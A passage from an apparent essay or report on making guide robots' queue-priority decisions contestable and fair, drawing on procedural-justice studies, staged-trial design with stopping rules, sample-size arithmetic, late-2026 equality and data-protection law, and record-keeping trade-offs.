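Ng does not report testing the pattern and leaves some practical questions open, such as how quickly staff must respond. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a general test for AI-backed decisions: whether people can see how to challenge them, get prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. When the wait is five minutes, prompt reconsideration has to come within a minute or so. The attendant who chose the mode is not an impartial judge of that choice, so someone else should handle any complaint that remains after the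 tourist has caught the train.

The challenge also delays the person being helped. If the robot spends half a minute explaining itself to the tourist, the person without a wallet waits that long. A button that calls an attendant avoids this.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists structural barriers that stop people from challenging algorithmic decisions. Some people never learn the reason for a decision, some have no way to appeal, and some can appeal only to reviewers without clear standards. A station with a good appeal button could still have the last problem. Unless the deployer writes down the grounds for a successful challenge, such as a misheard request or a missed departure time, the tourist's chances depend on who is on duty.

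### Evidence from snacks, loans and job applications

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups divide food they would take home. An algorithm first divided the food using everyone's stated preferences. Participants then saw an explanation of the algorithm and a table of who had wanted what. Finally, they could change the division, first individually and then by agreement with their group. After each phase, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the result was fair.

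The published ratings are split between people who were satisfied at the start and people who weren't. Combining the two groups gives these averages.

| Fairness of | After the division | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Whole group's division | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The chance to change the division seems to have helped much more than the explanation, although only 22 per cent of the groups changed anything. Many people who tried to improve the division found that they couldn't. Among people who had been happy with their own share, the explanation lowered ratings from 6.50 to 5.89, partly because they learned from it that someone else had done worse or better.

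Every group went through the phases in the same order, and the last phase also let people talk to each other, so the study can't separate the effect of control from the effect of conversation. Ng's tourist would have less control and less conversation, since the tourist can't renegotiate with the person who lost the wallet or see how much that person needs help. Announcing the mode is therefore more like the explanation than the chance to change the result, and may do little for fairness on its own.

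In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested appeals more directly. They told 267 people online about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. They varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human expert oversaw the decision, and whether Kim could contest it. The right to contest made the process seem fairer and accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness that the other factors left unexplained, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

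Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings of voice averaged −1.84 without an appeal, and −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal tested. A deployer that adds a complaints button should expect people to dislike the process less, but not necessarily to feel heard.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face. Each person made eight such choices between systems whose features varied at random. Human review after rejection raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points, and an independent bias audit raised it by about 7. Giving a human the final decision raised it by 27 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent.

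Human involvement mattered a great deal in this experiment and not at all in the loan study, but the human's role differed. The bank's expert oversaw an algorithm, while the human in the hiring systems made the decision. Wang and colleagues' participants also compared systems side by side, which makes any difference easier to notice. For a station, this suggests that a supervisor watching the robot on a screen may reassure people less than an attendant who can overrule it.

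Wang and colleagues also found that people valued the appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when errors were more common. This supports the idea that procedure matters for its own sake, and means that users of a more accurate robot would still need a way to complain.

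But participants knew only that a review was available, not how well it worked. A deployer could presumably win the same approval by offering a review and never answering requests for it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes an earlier survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or a similar decision. Many had trouble with the process, including a lack of instructions and requests that got no response.

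### What a fair procedure can't fix

Suppose a mall adds "loyalty-card holders first" to its robot's menu of modes, announces the mode clearly and answers every challenge within a minute. A man with painful legs and no card complains, and the attendant correctly tells him that the robot followed its rule. The procedure worked as intended, but the rule is bad, and explaining or appealing individual decisions can't help much with that. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, made a similar point about systems that are "badly designed on purpose".

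Ng's challenges are designed to leave the rule unchanged, so the deployer needs a separate way for people to question the menu. Ng suggests checking whether challenges lead to later changes in the menu. A public list of complaints about each mode, with the changes that followed, would let outsiders check this too. It would also help if people outside the company had approved the menu, because the deployer's authority is limited, as discussed earlier.

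The people the robot treats worst may also be the least able to object. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, mostly from universities and companies. Many submitters wanted appeals to be clear, easy to reach and affordable, and some pointed out that people with little time, money or education would otherwise be left out. At a station, the tourist with four minutes to catch a train won't stop to object. Someone who can't speak can't make a spoken challenge, and someone in a wheelchair may not be able to reach a button on the robot's chest.

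Complaint counts are misleading when some groups complain less often than others. In a hypothetical example, a robot wrongly makes 60 hurried people and 30 unhurried people wait. If 5 per cent of the hurried people and 40 per cent of the unhurried people complain, the deployer receives 3 complaints from hurried people and 12 from unhurried people. It would conclude that the robot mainly wrongs unhurried people, although it wrongs twice as many hurried people.

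One remedy is to let others complain for them. In *Understanding contestability on the margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) found that people facing decisions about public services often rely on intermediaries for help with the process, such as lawyers and workers at non-governmental organisations. In a concourse, the intermediary could be a carer, an attendant or the woman on the bench. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends collective challenges for harms such as discrimination, which one person can rarely prove. For example, a disability organisation with access to the records might be able to show that the robot makes wheelchair users wait too often, which no single wheelchair user can show.

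The deployer shouldn't wait for complaints. As a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG wrote in one of the Australian submissions, "The onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims." A reviewer could examine a random sample of deferrals every week, including those nobody challenged.

Staff may also take the blame for decisions they barely control, a risk Ng warns about. The attendant who picked "urgency-first" from a menu of three didn't write the menu and can't influence how the robot recognises urgency, but is the only person the tourist can complain to. Blame can also shift to users. After seeing how their preferences had led to the division, 12 participants in Lee and colleagues' study blamed bad results on people's inputs rather than on the algorithm. A robot that tells Bob "you ranked parents above elderly people" could have the same effect, even if the designers' list gave him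 no better option.

Several of the Australian submissions held that whoever can influence a decision should be accountable for it. For a guide robot, that might work as follows.

| Complaint | Who can put it right |
|---|---|
| The menu contains an unfair rule | The deployer |
| Staff chose the wrong mode for the crowd | The manager responsible for the shift |
| The robot misheard someone or ignored the mode | The maker, and the deployer that accepted the robot |
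| Nobody answered the button | The deployer, if it didn't provide enough staff |

The record of each decision should therefore include who approved the menu, who chose the mode and which version of the software was running.

### Four stages, with reasons to stop

A deployer can find many of these problems before the public meets the robot. Before each stage begins, the deployer should write down the grounds for stopping and give someone outside the project the power to enforce them, because a manager who has already bought the robot will be tempted to continue.

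Written scenarios are the cheapest way to start. Ng suggests comparing three robots: one that doesn't disclose its rule, one that announces it, and one that announces it and accepts challenges. Participants should read about the first few people in a queue, then say whom the robot will serve next and why. If most can't, the rule is too complicated or the announcement is bad, and the trial should stop until the designers have fixed the problem. The trial should also stop if the people whom the rule would most often keep waiting understand it and can appeal, but still reject it, because better wording won't change that.

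The next step is a Wizard-of-Oz study, a staged encounter in which a hidden operator controls the robot so that researchers can test the procedure before the software is ready. Participants would have real errands, with a small reward for finishing on time, and actors would interrupt them. The group should include wheelchair users and people who are deaf, blind or unable to speak. The researchers should tell everyone about the operator afterwards. If any of these groups can't complete a challenge in the time available, the robot isn't ready for a public building, even if the average participant is satisfied.

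In the third stage, the robot works in the building but staff decide whom it serves. It records the choice it would have made but doesn't show it to staff, who might otherwise follow it. Independent judges can then examine the cases where the robot and staff disagreed, since staff aren't always right. Staff should also change the mode regularly to see whether the robot's choices change with it. The vision-language models tested on household scenes often didn't change their choices when told to put a different value first, and a robot that does the same should not move to the next stage.

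The third stage must be long to catch rare but serious errors. A robot that would abandon someone in a dangerous place in one conflict out of 100 still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without making that choice. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the deployer needs about 3,000 conflicts without such an error. This stage also can't show how people react to the robot's choices, because nobody experiences them.

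Limited service comes last, perhaps for a few hours a day on one floor, with errands that can wait and an attendant close by. Some events should stop the service the first time they happen, such as leaving a blind visitor on a staircase or telling one user about another's illness. Other problems show up only as patterns, so the deployer should pause the service if staff regularly miss their promised response time, or if one group waits more often than others with similar needs.

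Checking for patterns every week makes false alarms more likely. If a deployer tests for a gap ten times as the data come in, each time at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads to an investigation. Before concluding that the robot discriminates, the deployer should use a stricter threshold that allows for the repeated tests.

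### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a robot that makes wheelchair users wait 60 per cent of the time and other people 50 per cent. They choose 5 per cent significance, so a robot that treats both groups alike will look biased in one trial out of 20. They also choose 80 per cent power, so a trial will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

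*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The trial needs about 770 people in total. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would require about 3,120, so a small pilot that finds no difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The formula assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. That would be true in a staged trial where each participant meets the robot once and competes with an actor. It isn't true when a wheelchair user competes with another participant, because exactly one of them waits. If all the conflicts are of this kind and wheelchair users wait in 60 per cent of them, the others wait in 40 per cent, not 50.

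The right question is then whether wheelchair users wait in more than half of these conflicts, and the researchers need about 194 conflicts to answer it. An analyst who enters the two people in each conflict as separate results counts the same evidence twice, and a perfectly even-handed robot would then look biased in about one trial out of six.

Results from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a test in which people take part repeatedly needs more results. If each volunteer takes part five times and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 385 results per group must be multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group then needs 693 results, from about 139 people.

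These numbers are large for a single building. A robot that has one conflict a day between a wheelchair user and someone else would take more than six months to reach 194. Limited service is therefore a poor way to look for moderate unfairness, and most of that testing has to happen in the staged encounters.

### The law in late 2026

No law mentioned here determines whether Alice or Bob should go first, but several limit how a robot may decide, equality law most directly. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, unless the service provider can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Serving the shortest task first could be such a rule if it keeps slow walkers waiting. Providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and the Act allows them to treat disabled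 people more favourably than others, so a robot may lawfully give priority to someone who can't stand for long.

British public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A hospital that relies on a robot maker's assurances could make the same mistake. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies and businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications to their policies for disabled people. In the European Union, protection against disability discrimination in services still depends largely on national law.

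Data protection law limits what the robot may know about its users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information, including information about disability, as a special category that organisations may use only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and it is doubtful that it is when people who keep their health private may wait longer, as with Reichert and colleagues' robot.

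Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lyons and colleagues explain that when consent or a contract makes such a decision lawful, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Losing five minutes in a shopping centre would hardly count as a significant effect, but missing an operation might. Britain relaxed its version of this article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

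The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. Choosing whom to guide through a mall isn't on the list, but two entries could apply to a service robot. One covers systems that set priorities for emergency services or sort emergency patients, which might include a hospital robot that ranks people in an emergency department. The other covers emotion recognition from biometric data. It might apply to Ng's robot if the robot inferred distress from a person's face or voice, but probably not if it relied on what the person said.

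Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using one. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

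Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A hospital could write a required level into its contract with the robot's maker. BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, helps designers identify ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, and reduce the risks. Neither standard includes a rule for deciding which user's values take priority, so a robot could do well on both and still follow a bad one.

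### Records, deletion and what a wait reveals

Ng wants the robot to keep records so that people can review its decisions. Reichert and colleagues' robot instead deletes each user's data once it no longer needs them. This protects both Alice and Bob. But if Bob interrupts Alice and loses the negotiation, the robot deletes his data first, when the negotiation ends, even though he is the one likely to complain. By the time he finds an attendant, the system may be unable to show why he lost.

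Ng's record doesn't fully solve this. It would show that the robot made the tourist wait under "urgency-first", but not necessarily why it rated the lost wallet as more urgent, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

A reasonable compromise is to record each decision without names. The record could contain the times of the two requests, the mode, the conditions that decided the outcome and how long the wait lasted. The person who waits would get a code to quote in a complaint. After, say, two weeks, the system would delete the conditions and keep only the totals, unless someone had challenged the decision. The deployer of a high-risk system would have to keep its logs longer.

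Removing names doesn't make such a record anonymous. If only one wheelchair user came through the concourse at 10:14, any attendant who was there can tell whose record it is. So the attendants who answer the button shouldn't be able to see the conditions, and a separate reviewer should handle complaints that depend on the conditions.

Deletion also makes unfairness harder to detect, because a deployer can't compare how often disabled people and other people wait if it doesn't know who is disabled. Staged tests avoid some of this difficulty, since volunteers can agree to let researchers record their conditions for that purpose. Visitors shouldn't have to agree to this just to find the pharmacy.

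Even a robot that keeps no records can reveal one user's condition when it explains its choice to another. If it announces "urgent needs first" and leaves with Alice, Bob learns that it has classed her need as urgent. If it announces a mode that favours vulnerable people, he learns that it has classed her as vulnerable.

A user could even exploit this, as a calculation with the self-negotiation formula shows. Oscar is elderly and belongs to none of the other listed groups. He ranks health conditions at 5, elderly people at 4 and the other four groups at 1, so his own case scores 4. A young woman without a health condition can score at most 4, even if she has a small child, is disabled, is in a hurry and is anxious in crowds, and that isn't enough to take the robot from him. If she gets it anyway, Oscar knows that she has a health condition, even though the robot hasn't told him.

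A vaguer announcement, such as "I have to help someone else first", reveals less but gives Bob less to challenge. The deployer could stop people from changing their ranks just before they use the robot, which would make Oscar's trick harder to repeat. It could also let a reviewer see both sides and tell Bob only whether the robot applied its rule correctly. Bob would then have to trust the reviewer, so it would be better to choose one who doesn't work for the deployer.
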